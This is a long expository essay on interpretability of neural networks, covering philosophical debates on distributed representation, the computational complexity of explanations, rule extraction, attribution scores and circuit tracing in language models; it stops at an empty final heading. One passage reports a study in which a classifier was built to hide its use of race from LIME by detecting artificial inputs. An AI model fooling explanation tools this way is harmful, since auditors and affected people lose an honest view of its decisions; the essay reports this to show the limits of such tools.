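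Two hidden units are enough to apply this rule. The first could have a weight of 1 from each of the eight trait inputs, a weight of −3 from each of the two inputs that are on only for fish, and a bias of −3.5. Its total is then positive only when a dog or a cat has a trait with four or more 1s. For "Dogs have fur", the total is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. The second could have a weight of −1 from each trait input, a weight of 4 from each of the two fish inputs, and a bias of −4.5. Its total is then positive only when a fish has a trait with fewer than four 1s. For "Dogs have fur", the total is −4 − 4.5 = −8.5. The output unit accepts a statement if either hidden unit is active.

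This network doesn't store "Dogs have fur" as a separate item, so nobody could find it there. But its answer is easy to explain, because the network groups dogs with cats, and fur is one of the traits it associates with that group. The network that Ramsey and colleagues trained may have learned something much messier. Still, even if no part of a network represents a statement from its training data, some part may represent a more general statement that nobody thought to look for.

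The comparison between the two trained networks is also weaker than it looks. A layer of four logistic units has 4! × 2⁴ = 384 versions that compute the same function, so two networks that started from different random weights would probably differ in almost every weight even if both had learned the same sixteen statements.

It is even possible to add "Fish have eggs" to the first network without disturbing anything else. Two of the sixteen inputs are on only in the code for eggs. An engineer could change just the eight weights that lead from those inputs to the hidden units, and the sixteen old answers would stay exactly the same. (A crude version of this change would make the network accept "Cats have eggs" as well.)

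Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, had already attacked the argument with a counterexample. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the units and connections that store one item are active, every other item stored there must be active too. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes the counterexample as a very simple distributed network in which a single item can be added or deleted.

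A defender can fairly answer that whatever an engineer can remove by itself isn't really distributed, and the same answer applies to the eight weights for eggs. But this makes distribution a matter of degree. We would then have to study a given network to find out whether it has parts that stand for statements, because we could no longer infer this just from how people train networks.

Another objection, from Egan, is that even if no small part of a network stands for a statement, a large and scattered part might, and it could still cause the output. Egan compares this to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a single cause although its chemical structure probably has no special significance in biochemistry. A cause can therefore be a single thing in one science and an arbitrary-looking collection in another. This answers the claim that a distributed fact can't cause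 anything, but it is less useful to an engineer who still has to find the collection.

### Grouping the activity of hidden units

The philosopher Andy Clark looked for such collections in the activity of hidden units, and discussed the method at length in *Associative Engines* (1993). In this method, researchers run many inputs through a network, record the activity of all the hidden units for each one, and group the inputs that produce the most similar patterns. The standard example is NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it developed one characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for vowels and another for consonants, rather than a separate unit for each.

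Ramsey and colleagues also claimed that the many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. Clark replied that networks with very different weights can still group their inputs in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell later supported this by finding strongly similar patterns of activity in networks with different structures that had learned the same task. The philosopher Nicholas Shea went further and argued that the groups themselves carry the meaning, rather than single units or single patterns.

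However, a tidy grouping can come from the data. In *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, Thornton (1994) reconsidered these analyses after Finch and Chater had obtained linguistically meaningful categories from simple statistics of language. If counting which words occur together is enough to separate nouns from verbs, a network's hidden activity may separate them too, whether or not the network uses the difference. Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks raise the same doubt.

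*How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) gives a similar warning. It ties what a network's parts represent to the algorithm the network carries out, so researchers who are too lenient about what counts as carrying out an algorithm will find far too many representations. The obvious check is to change the activity in a part and see whether the output changes as the proposed meaning would predict.

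### What was active at the time

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a belief might be a pattern of activity in a network's hidden units. When their network receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. They rejected this idea because the pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without once thinking about it.

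This is a good objection to a theory of belief, but a decision is also a brief event. To explain why a network gave a warning at three o'clock, an engineer needs to know what was active in the network then. Even if a network's knowledge lies in its weights, they may be the wrong place to look for the reason behind one output.

Chalmers (2025) makes this distinction explicit in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, placing a network's lasting attitudes, such as standing beliefs, in its weights and its current attitudes in its activity. Chalmers wants researchers to look for *propositions*, which are complete statements that can be true or false, and for the attitude a system takes to each one. Finding concepts is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, the features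 "bearing" and "worn" might both be active in a motor monitor because the bearing is worn, or because the monitor is ruling that out.

The long-term aim is *thought logging*, Chalmers's term for keeping a running list of a system's goals and judgments. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also link each entry to the ones that led to it, much like the record MYCIN used to answer WHY queries. Nobody can produce such a log for a large network yet, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

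Some experiments, though, have found single statements inside a network. In 2023 researchers studied a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. They trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to detect facts about the board from the network's activity, such as whether there was a black tile on the square e4. When they altered the activity so that the probe's output changed from black to white, the network made moves that better suited a white tile there. So the activity contained a statement about one square, and that statement affected the network's moves. This is evidence against the idea that networks contain nothing an explanation could cite. But each statement needed its own probe, and the researchers had to know the true state of the board to train it.

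The results for language models were less clear. In 2022 researchers found a middle layer of a model that mattered for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and adjusted it so that the model answered "Rome". The change carried over to related questions, such as where to fly to see the tower. But when given the reverse prompt, "Rome has a tower called", the model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". If the researchers had replaced one statement with another, the answers should have changed in both directions.

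Later work has begun to connect concepts into statements. In 2024 researchers found that a language model links a name to a country by giving both a shared value in one part of its activity. Using probes for names, countries and these links, they could read out statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". The readable units that researchers described in 2026 mostly represent concepts, such as the name "John", and have yet to be connected into statements in this way.

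### Whether an explanation has to cite statements

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science all apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. They reject the idea that networks need a special kind of explanation.

In one account of explanation, we explain an event by deducing it from a law and some facts. A steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract steel and somebody has brought a magnet close. The motor unit's output of 0.73 can be deduced in much the same way from its formula and the two readings, and the deduction is only longer for a network with 271 weights and biases. In a second account, we cite a probability, as when a doctor explains a case of breast cancer by a mutated gene that makes the disease more likely. In a third, we trace causal processes. In a fourth, we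 describe the parts of a mechanism and what each part does, as biologists do when they explain how cells make proteins.

On all four accounts, extra complexity can make an explanation long, unwieldy or even bad, but the result is still an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that networks lack *understandability* instead. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people can understand better.

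Part of this disagreement is about the word "explanation". If an explanation has to be in terms its user understands, the complaint about networks still holds, though it would go by a different name. Chalmers adds a reason to want more than the deduction. A description of the algorithm might predict everything a system does, but it would be hard for people to follow, miss generalisations, and not tell them why the system acted as it did.

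But Erasmus and colleagues are right that citing stored statements is only one way to explain something, even to ordinary users. An operator can understand and act on explanations such as "the warning would not have come on if the temperature had been normal" or "vibration and temperature were both high, and that is enough for a warning whatever the other readings are". Neither refers to anything stored inside the network, and an engineer can test both by running the network on other readings. So it may be possible to explain a decision from the network's behaviour even if nobody can explain it from the network's parts. Such explanations leave out what the network has learned in general, which an engineer would need to know to predict how it will treat an unfamiliar motor.

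### Secrecy, lack of training and size

People also fail to understand computer systems for reasons that have nothing to do with distributed storage. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished deliberate secrecy, the lack of technical training among the public, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. Burrell calls all of these opacity. Only the mismatch remains once a trained engineer has full access to a system, and it helps to divide it further into size and encoding:

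| Obstacle | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A bank refuses to release its credit model | Access to the model |
| Lack of training | A patient receives a printout of the weights | Training, or help from an expert |
| Size | A decision tree has 100,000 leaves | A tool that picks out the relevant part |
| Encoding | A network stores sixteen statements in 73 numbers | A key to what the patterns mean |

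A decision tree is a branching set of questions about a case. Each answer leads to another question or to a *leaf*, which holds the decision. If every question has two possible answers, a tree with 100,000 leaves contains 99,999 questions. Even someone who read them all would hardly understand the tree as a whole.

An engineer can follow a single decision even when the whole tree is too large to read. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) points out that each input follows just one path from the top of the tree to a leaf. If the tree is well balanced, that path has at most 17 questions, which take a minute or two to read. The animal network is so small that all its numbers fit on half a page, yet nobody can read the reason for even one answer from them. The way a model encodes knowledge can therefore make its decisions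 hard to explain even when the model is small.

The path through a large tree doesn't always explain its decision well. A lopsided tree can have paths thousands of questions long, and a question like "Is pixel 4,031 brighter than 0.6?" means little to anyone. Paths can also contain questions that made no difference. Suppose a tree first tests temperature and then, on both branches, gives a warning if vibration is high. The path for a hot, shaking motor includes its temperature even though this didn't affect the result, so someone still has to work out which inputs mattered.

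### How hard it is to find the inputs that mattered

Barceló and colleagues treat this as a problem for a computer and ask how fast the work grows with the size of the model. They consider models whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Write $M(x)$ for the output of model $M$ on case $x$. A set $S$ of inputs is a *sufficient reason* for that output if

$$M(x') = M(x) \quad \text{for every case } x' \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on all the inputs in } S$$

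In other words, the inputs in $S$ determine the output, whatever values the other inputs take. The full set of inputs always does this, so the interesting question is how small $S$ can be.

For a linear model, the smallest set is easy to find. The motor unit has weights of 3 for vibration and 2 for temperature, and a bias of −4. Suppose it also has a weight of 0.5 for noise and gives a warning whenever the total is 0 or more. If all three inputs are 1, the total is 1.5. To find the smallest reason, we fix the inputs one at a time, starting with the one that could lower the total most if it changed. With only vibration fixed, the total could fall to −1, so vibration isn't enough. With temperature fixed as well, the total can't fall below 1, so the smallest sufficient reason is vibration and temperature. The same procedure works for thousands of inputs.

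The inputs to a multilayer network can't be ranked this way, because the effect of one input depends on the others. The straightforward method is to try every possible set of inputs and, for each set, every combination of values for the remaining inputs. With 30 inputs, there are 142,506 sets of five, each with about 34 million combinations to check, so the search could take 4.8 trillion runs of the network. At a billion runs a second, this would take about 80 minutes with 30 inputs and about six million years with 60.

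Cleverer methods exist, but Barceló and colleagues proved limits on how much any method can help in general:

| Question | Linear models | Decision trees and similar diagrams | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ inputs? | Easy | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Would changing at most $k$ inputs reverse the output? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
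| With some inputs fixed, how many cases give the output 1? | #P-complete | Easy | #P-complete |

"Easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For *NP-complete* problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *coNP-complete* problems are the reverse, in that a computer can quickly check a counterexample that proves the answer is no. *$\Sigma_2^p$-complete* problems are probably harder, since they would stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. *#P-complete* problems require counting solutions, which experts believe is even harder.

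Every question is hardest to answer for neural networks, or tied for hardest. Trees and linear models are each easier on one of the questions where they differ, so neither is simply more interpretable than the other. Barceló and colleagues also proved that some questions are harder to answer for deep networks than for shallow ones.

Finding the smallest sufficient set for a tree is NP-complete, but a computer can quickly find a set with no superfluous inputs, because checking whether a set is sufficient is fast. It starts with the inputs on the path through the tree and drops them one at a time, keeping the set sufficient, until it can drop no more. A different set may still be smaller. For the hot, shaking motor, this would remove the temperature and leave the vibration. In a multilayer network, each of these checks is itself a hard problem.

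Explaining a decision doesn't get much easier if the explanation only has to hold with high probability. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies the problem of finding a small set of inputs that keeps the output the same with a given probability, such as 95%, when the other inputs are random. This problem is complete for the class $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, which computer scientists assume is much harder than NP. According to *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021), the problem is in NP for decision trees.

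Wäldchen and colleagues showed that, with $d$ inputs, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha$ above 0, unless every NP problem can be solved quickly. As a rough illustration, 10,000 inputs and an $\alpha$ of 0.1 give a factor of about 4,000, and a guarantee that loose would be nearly worthless.

The difficulty of computing other kinds of explanation also depends on the type of model. An "even if" explanation tells the user how far the inputs could have changed without changing the output. For instance, it might say that the warning would have come on even if the motor had been cool. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) shows that these, too, are easier to compute for linear models and tree-like diagrams than for multilayer networks.

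Looking inside the network is also hard. Researchers often search for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that accounts for part of its behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of this search are intractable for multilayer networks, and that many remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. They also found more modest questions about circuits that a computer can answer efficiently.

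### Hard cases and ordinary networks

All these results concern the worst case. Given the usual assumptions, they rule out a method that is fast for every network and every input, but a particular trained network may be much easier to explain. Engineers regularly solve large NP-complete problems in scheduling and chip design because the cases they meet are rarely the worst ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same is true of trained networks. Until someone has tested a fast method on a given network, an engineer shouldn't assume that the reason it finds is the smallest one, or even that it is sufficient.

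The results also don't support the premise that a network's parts don't stand for statements. Wäldchen and colleagues proved theirs for *Boolean circuits*, which they treat as a special case of neural networks. Each unit in such a circuit follows a rule as simple as "on if both inputs are on". Even though anyone can read every unit, the smallest reason for an output can still be infeasible to find. The difficulty comes from the number of ways in which simple parts combine, so knowing what every unit in a network stands for would not remove it.

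This difficulty isn't unique to neural networks either. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) considers whether a given input belongs to any sufficient reason with no superfluous inputs. This is easy to decide for a single decision tree. For random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many trees, the paper's best general upper limit on the problem's difficulty is the same as for neural networks, though this shows only that the problem is no harder than that limit. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) shows that even for a single tree, counting the sufficient reasons that include a given input is #P-complete.

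An explanation that is easy for a computer to find may still be useless to a person. Most of these questions are easy for a computer to answer about a linear model with a million inputs, but the model's smallest sufficient reason might contain 200,000 of those inputs. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right notion of interpretability.

Their definition is also stricter than most users need. A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that never occur, such as a motor that runs at full speed and draws no current. A reason that held only for readings a real motor could produce would often be shorter and more useful, but someone would first have to specify those readings.

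## How far a trained network can be made readable

Even if nobody can explain a decision by reading a network's weights, there are other ways to describe what the network does. The oldest is rule extraction. Newer methods score how much each input contributed to an output, trace the calculation inside a language model, or have the model write out its reasons. All of these methods leave out part of what the network does, and we can tell which part is missing for only some of them.

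### Rules from single units

Zhou follows Andrews and colleagues in separating *decompositional* methods, which turn each unit inside a network into rules, from *pedagogical* methods, which only feed the network inputs and record its outputs.

A simple decompositional method searches each unit for combinations of inputs that turn it on. Suppose a hidden unit has four on-off inputs, each with a weight of 2, and a bias of −5. Three active inputs give a total of 1 and turn the unit on, while two give −1 and don't. The search finds four combinations of three inputs, and a single *M-of-N* rule can replace them all: the unit is on if at least three of its four inputs are on. The method does the same for the output unit, then replaces each hidden unit in the output's rules with that unit's own rules, so the final rules contain only inputs and outputs.

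A unit with 30 on-off inputs has more than a billion combinations, so practical versions cut the search short. They also treat a hidden unit as either on or off, although a logistic unit may well output 0.6. In a deep network, the resulting errors carry over from one layer to the next. Thrun raised the more basic objection that a single hidden unit in a distributed network usually doesn't represent anything that belongs in a rule.

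*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that rules of this kind are never fully faithful to the network, and proposes networks whose units are logical formulas. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth runs from 0 to 1, and "A and B" has the value max(0, a + b − 1). A ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes this value. For example, if vibration is high to degree 0.9 and temperature to degree 0.8, both are high to degree 0.7. If every unit meets the required conditions, the formula describes the network exactly. Otherwise, the method measures how far off the formula is. The method can't explain an ordinary network already in use, because an engineer has to build the network this way.

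### Rules with a proof

Thrun wanted rules that are guaranteed to hold for an ordinary network, whatever its units stand for. His method gives each unit a range of values instead of a single one and works out which ranges are possible together.

Take a logistic unit with weights of 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.5. Its first input lies somewhere in [0, 1] and its second in [0, 0.2]. The total is lowest when the first input is 0 and the second is 0.2, and highest when the first is 1 and the second is 0:

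$$2 \cdot 0 - 3 \cdot 0.2 + 0.5 = -0.1, \qquad 2 \cdot 1 - 3 \cdot 0 + 0.5 = 2.5$$

The logistic function rises as the unit's total rises, so the unit's output lies between about 0.48 and 0.92. This range is then an input range for the next layer, and the same calculation is repeated for each layer up to the output.

Suppose this is the output unit, and the system gives a warning when the output is above 0.5. The range from 0.48 to 0.92 includes values on both sides of 0.5, so it doesn't settle whether the network gives a warning. But if the second input is at most 0.1, the total can't fall below 0.2 and the output can't fall below 0.55. This proves the rule that the network gives a warning whenever the second input is at most 0.1, whatever the first input is.

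Thrun's program reaches the same result by contradiction. It assumes that the output is 0.5 or less, which means the total is 0 or less. With the second input at most 0.1, the first would then have to be −0.1 or lower, which is impossible, so the rule has no exceptions. To find rules to check, the program starts from a single case, widens the ranges of its inputs a little at a time, and keeps each change if it can prove that the rule still holds.

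A calculated range can be wider than the true one. Suppose two hidden units always have the same value, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation from the two ranges alone gives anything from −1 to 1. Thrun's program analyses one layer of weights at a time and has this weakness, so it can miss a true rule, though it never accepts a false one.

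Thrun tried the method on a network that had learned the movements of a robot arm with five joints. A position was unsafe if the tip of the arm would hit the table. One of the rules was that the arm is safe if the second joint is at 90.5° or less and the third at 27.3° or less, and it covered 17.1% of all possible positions. Later rules covered far less:

| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
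|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each rule limits joints individually, so it describes a box, but the border between safe and unsafe positions is curved. Near the border the boxes become tiny, and no finite number of them would fill the space. An engineer can see which positions no rule covers, but these are the borderline positions where an operator most needs an explanation. Thrun wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

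In 2001 Palade, Neagu and Patton ran into the same problem on a much smaller task, classifying irises into three species from four measurements. Their network had only three hidden units, yet 25 rules covered just 42% of its behaviour, and it took 150 rules to cover 94%. The longer set has as many rules as the standard iris data set has examples.

Checking a rule is also hard in general. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a given rule holds for a ReLU network is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a network for which the rule "the output always stays below 1" holds exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also solve Boolean satisfiability, a famous hard problem. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun's program did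 this in the 1990s. It avoids the difficulty because it doesn't have to confirm every true rule.

### A tree learned from the network's answers

Pedagogical methods learn from examples of what the network does, without the proof. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) developed TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree this way.

An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data because every question divides the examples into smaller groups. TREPAN can create new cases, since the network will classify any input. At each point in the tree, TREPAN draws cases that fit the answers so far, runs the network on them, and chooses the question that best separates the network's outputs. Craven had it consider at least 10,000 cases before choosing a question, even in a heart disease task with records of only 303 patients. TREPAN stopped growing the tree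 at 31 questions.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Ordinary tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| Promoters (DNA where gene reading starts) | 90.6% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
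| Party of US representatives | 92.2% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% |

The most striking result is for heart disease, where a doctor who insisted on a tree would lose almost ten points of accuracy by growing it from the patient records, but only 1.3 points by growing it from the network. Craven chose tasks on which networks did better than trees, so the advantage would probably be smaller on other tasks.

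On the promoter task, the tree's prediction differed from the network's about one time in nine, and the tree doesn't show which cases these are. The trees are also more complex than the number of questions suggests. The promoter trees had about 12 questions on average but referred to inputs more than 100 times, because TREPAN can use M-of-N questions, which test several conditions at once, such as whether at least three of five hold.

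### Planes along the boundary

A slanted or curved boundary is awkward to describe with limits on single inputs. *Neural network explanation using inversion* (Saad and Wunsch, 2006) presents a method, HYPINV, that describes it with planes instead.

*Inversion* adjusts the inputs to a trained network, instead of the weights as in training, until the output reaches a chosen value. For a warning system, the useful value is 0.5, the boundary between giving a warning and not giving one.

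For example, the motor unit has weights of 3 for vibration and 2 for temperature, and a bias of −4. When both readings are 1, the total is 1 and the output is 0.73. The total falls fastest if vibration drops by 3 for every 2 that temperature drops, and it reaches 0, which marks the boundary, at a vibration of 0.77 and a temperature of 0.85. HYPINV fits a plane to the boundary at that point. With two inputs the plane is a line, 3 × vibration + 2 × temperature = 4, and for a single unit this line is the entire boundary. A network with hidden units can have a curved boundary, so HYPINV finds more points on it, fits a plane at each, and joins the planes with "and" and "or".

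Suppose a network gives a warning when the squares of vibration and temperature add up to more than 1, so that its boundary is a quarter circle. If the readings are spread evenly, a single straight line that touches the middle of the curve agrees with the network in 95.7% of cases. Two lines raise this to 98.2%, and four to 99.3%. Saad and Wunsch's method can therefore reach any fidelity the user wants, but only by making the rules more complex. A rule that uses one line is about as easy to understand as the motor unit, but a rule that combines forty lines is not.

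HYPINV is classed as pedagogical, although inversion by gradient descent normally uses the network's weights. Another version uses an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's outputs. A dissertation on the same technique, *Inversion for explanation capability of neural networks and query-based learning*, also uses inversion to choose the most informative new training examples.

### Rules from deep networks

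Most early experiments used small networks. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) judges pedagogical methods to be faster than decompositional ones, but many of the methods it reviews had been tried only on ordinary networks with few layers. Deep networks for images have thousands of inputs, none of which means much by itself.

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) extracts rules from such networks after a small change to their design. A fixed first layer rounds every input to one of a limited number of steps. The network's output can then change only at known values of each input, so the list of conditions a rule can use is finite. Even so, an image of 64 × 64 pixels with 255 steps per pixel has more than a million possible conditions.

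Fidex explains one case at a time. It starts with an empty rule and, at each step, adds the condition that most increases the rule's agreement with the network on the training cases the rule covers. It stops when agreement is complete or the rule reaches its maximum length. FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training case, ranks the rules by how many cases they cover, and keeps rules from the top of the list until they cover every training case.

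| Task | Model's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irises | 94.9% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 6,082 | 5.5 |
| Happy or unhappy faces | 90.8% | 86.2% | 93.1% | 6,765 | 4.4 |
| Cracks in buildings | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 1,104 | 14.2 |

The figures are averages over repeated trials, and the iris model is a group of 25 small networks. Four or five rules are enough for the iris model, compared with the 150 that Palade and colleagues needed. The two results aren't directly comparable, because FidexGlo's fidelity is calculated only on real flowers and gives no guarantee about other measurements.

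The network misclassifies about 6 digits in 1,000, while the rules extracted from it misclassify about 39. Extracting the rules could take around thirteen hours on 128 processors, and reading more than 6,000 of them would take a person days. A new image may also match none of the rules, in which case the user has to run Fidex again for that image alone.

The conditions in these rules concern the brightness of single pixels, so a person still has to interpret them. One rule for happy faces has conditions on pixels that fall on the teeth, a cheek fold and an eyebrow in many of the faces it covers. But the rule also covers a test image in which the teeth pixel falls on the lower lip and the eyebrow pixel falls on the nose. A reader who summarizes the rule as "the person is showing their teeth" can therefore be wrong about an image it covers.

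The iris rules were right slightly more often than the model they came from. Zhou noted that many researchers had seen this in earlier work. Fidelity and accuracy also differed in an earlier algorithm by Zhou and two colleagues, which produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting and the reverse under another.

Comparing accuracies is therefore a risky way to judge fidelity. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) does this, treating similar accuracies as a sign of high fidelity. Its best network was 96.3% accurate, and the rules extracted from it were 94% accurate. With these accuracies, the rules would agree with the network in 97.7% of cases if they made all of its mistakes and a few more, but in only 90.3% if the two never made the same mistake.

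### Scores for each input

Attribution methods avoid long lists of rules by scoring the inputs behind one output at a time. The best-known scores are *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of how to divide the winnings of a team. Let $v(S)$ be the network's output when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and all others have a reference value, such as 0 or the average. With $d$ inputs in total, which form the set $D$, the score of input $i$ is

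$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The last bracket is the change in output when input $i$ joins the inputs in $S$, and the fraction averages this change over every order in which the inputs could join.

For the motor unit, let both readings be 1 and the reference values 0. The output is 0.02 with neither reading, 0.27 with vibration alone, 0.12 with temperature alone, and 0.73 with both. Vibration raises the output by 0.25 if it is included first and by 0.61 if it is included second, so its score is the average, 0.43. Temperature raises it by 0.10 or 0.46, so its score is 0.28. The two scores add up to 0.71, the difference between the reference output and the actual one.

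The scores depend on the reference values. If the engineer compares this motor with a typical one whose readings are both 0.5, the scores become 0.34 and 0.21. The exact calculation doubles in size with each additional input, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample. *Fidex and FidexGlo* adds that Shapley values treat the inputs as independent. If vibration and temperature always rise together, the "vibration alone" case in the calculation matches no real motor.

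*LIME* approximates the network only in the neighbourhood of one case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the network on each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. When both readings are very close to 1, the motor unit behaves almost like a linear formula with slopes of 0.59 for vibration and 0.39 for temperature, so a fall of 0.1 in vibration lowers the output by about 0.06. These slopes would be badly wrong for a motor whose readings are both 0, where the slope for vibration is only 0.05. The user has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and a wider one gives different slopes.

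For images, many methods show the scores as a *heat map*, with the most important areas in the brightest colours. *Fidex and FidexGlo* gives the example of a network that examines moles for skin cancer. The heat map highlights the mole whether or not the network's answer is cancer, so it shows which pixels mattered but not what about them led to the answer.

### Where the scores mislead

Different methods can disagree about the same output. Suppose a warning level is the sum of vibration and temperature, up to a maximum of 1, and both readings are 1. A small change in either reading makes no difference, so LIME with a small neighbourhood gives both a score of 0. Shapley values with a reference of 0 give each reading 0.5. LIME has measured the effect of small changes, and the Shapley values have divided the credit for the whole rise from 0 to 1. An operator who saw only the scores might conclude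 either that neither reading matters or that both matter equally. (In fact, either one is enough for the maximum warning.)

In 2022 Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists and found that such disagreements were common in practice, and that people often resolved them with rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method. A worse problem is that some heat maps don't explain what the network has learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, and a few popular methods still produced nearly the same pictures. Those pictures looked reasonable because they traced the edges in the image.

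LIME also relies on artificial cases, which someone can exploit to hide how a classifier makes its decisions. In 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that used race to judge real people but switched to an irrelevant input whenever a case looked artificial. LIME's scores pointed to the irrelevant input.

Explanations also have proved limits, which apply even if nobody is cheating. For example, two networks could take temperature as their only input. The first network's output always equals the reading. The second's rises to 1 at a reading of 0.25, then falls, passing through 0.5 at a reading of 0.5. Both outputs are 0 at the reference reading of 0. At a reading of 0.5, any method whose scores add up to the difference from the reference output must therefore give temperature a score of 0.5 in both networks, even though cooling the motor slightly would lower the first output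 and raise the second.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. Their result covers methods that are *complete*, meaning the scores add up in this way, and *linear*, meaning the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Shapley values have both properties. For any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input. The scores can still be useful for some models. In the motor unit, for instance, raising either reading always raises the output, and the scores correctly reflect this, but a user needs to know that the model behaves this way before relying on them.

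Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what question to ask and then testing it directly on the model. In the example, running each network once more with a reading of 0.45 gives 0.45 for the first and 0.6 for the second, which shows what cooling would do.

### Tracing a computation inside a language model

Rules and scores describe a network from its inputs and outputs, and many networks could share the same description. *Circuit tracing* is an attempt to follow the steps in between. In 2025 Anthropic published a version for language models. It first trains a second network, related to a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the hidden units using features that people can name. For one prompt, the method then calculates how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. It removes the weakest links, and researchers study the diagram that remains.

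When Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed features for Texas leading to the answer, Austin. To test whether the Texas features affected the answer, the researchers replaced them with features for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

The method leaves out a lot. In a small test model, replacing the hidden units with the new features preserved the model's most likely next word in only about half of cases. The diagrams represent whatever the features fail to reproduce as error terms, which have no interpretation. The diagrams also don't show how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. Anthropic got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even a short prompt could take a person several hours to analyze.

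In 2026 Arora and colleagues instead traced circuits directly through the hidden units. About a hundred units were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Agreement is a small part of grammar, and the result doesn't show what share of the model's overall behaviour can be traced this way.

Such a share is easier to measure when the model performs only one task. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that people might use to detect spam, sarcasm or toxic comments. They used the J-lens to list words that the model represents internally while it processes a text. For one negative review, the list included "worse" and "amazing", although neither word was in the text. The program picks the words whose presence on the list best separates the model's two answers and combines them in a rule, typically by adding up a weight for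 each.

Across six tasks with two possible answers each, a rule using one such word matched the model's answer in 76.7% of cases on average, and a rule using 16 words matched it in 88.8%. Always guessing the model's more common answer would match it in 50–57% of cases. Rules based on words that occurred in the text did much worse, so the internal words carry information that the words in the text do not.

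But the rules are least faithful when the models are wrong, which is when an engineer would most want an explanation. The models gave wrong answers to 281 test texts, and the rules reproduced only 66.2% of those answers, where a coin toss would reproduce half. When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the models' answers, fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%, so much of the agreement must come from texts that both the models and the rules get right.

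They then replaced the model with a small program that guesses the internal words from the text and applies the same rule. Extra training on the original model's answers raised the program's agreement with that model from 91.1% to 93.3%. The gain did not come from guessing the internal words more faithfully, so a program that matches the model's answers better may not explain the reasons for them any better.

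### Reasons that a model writes itself

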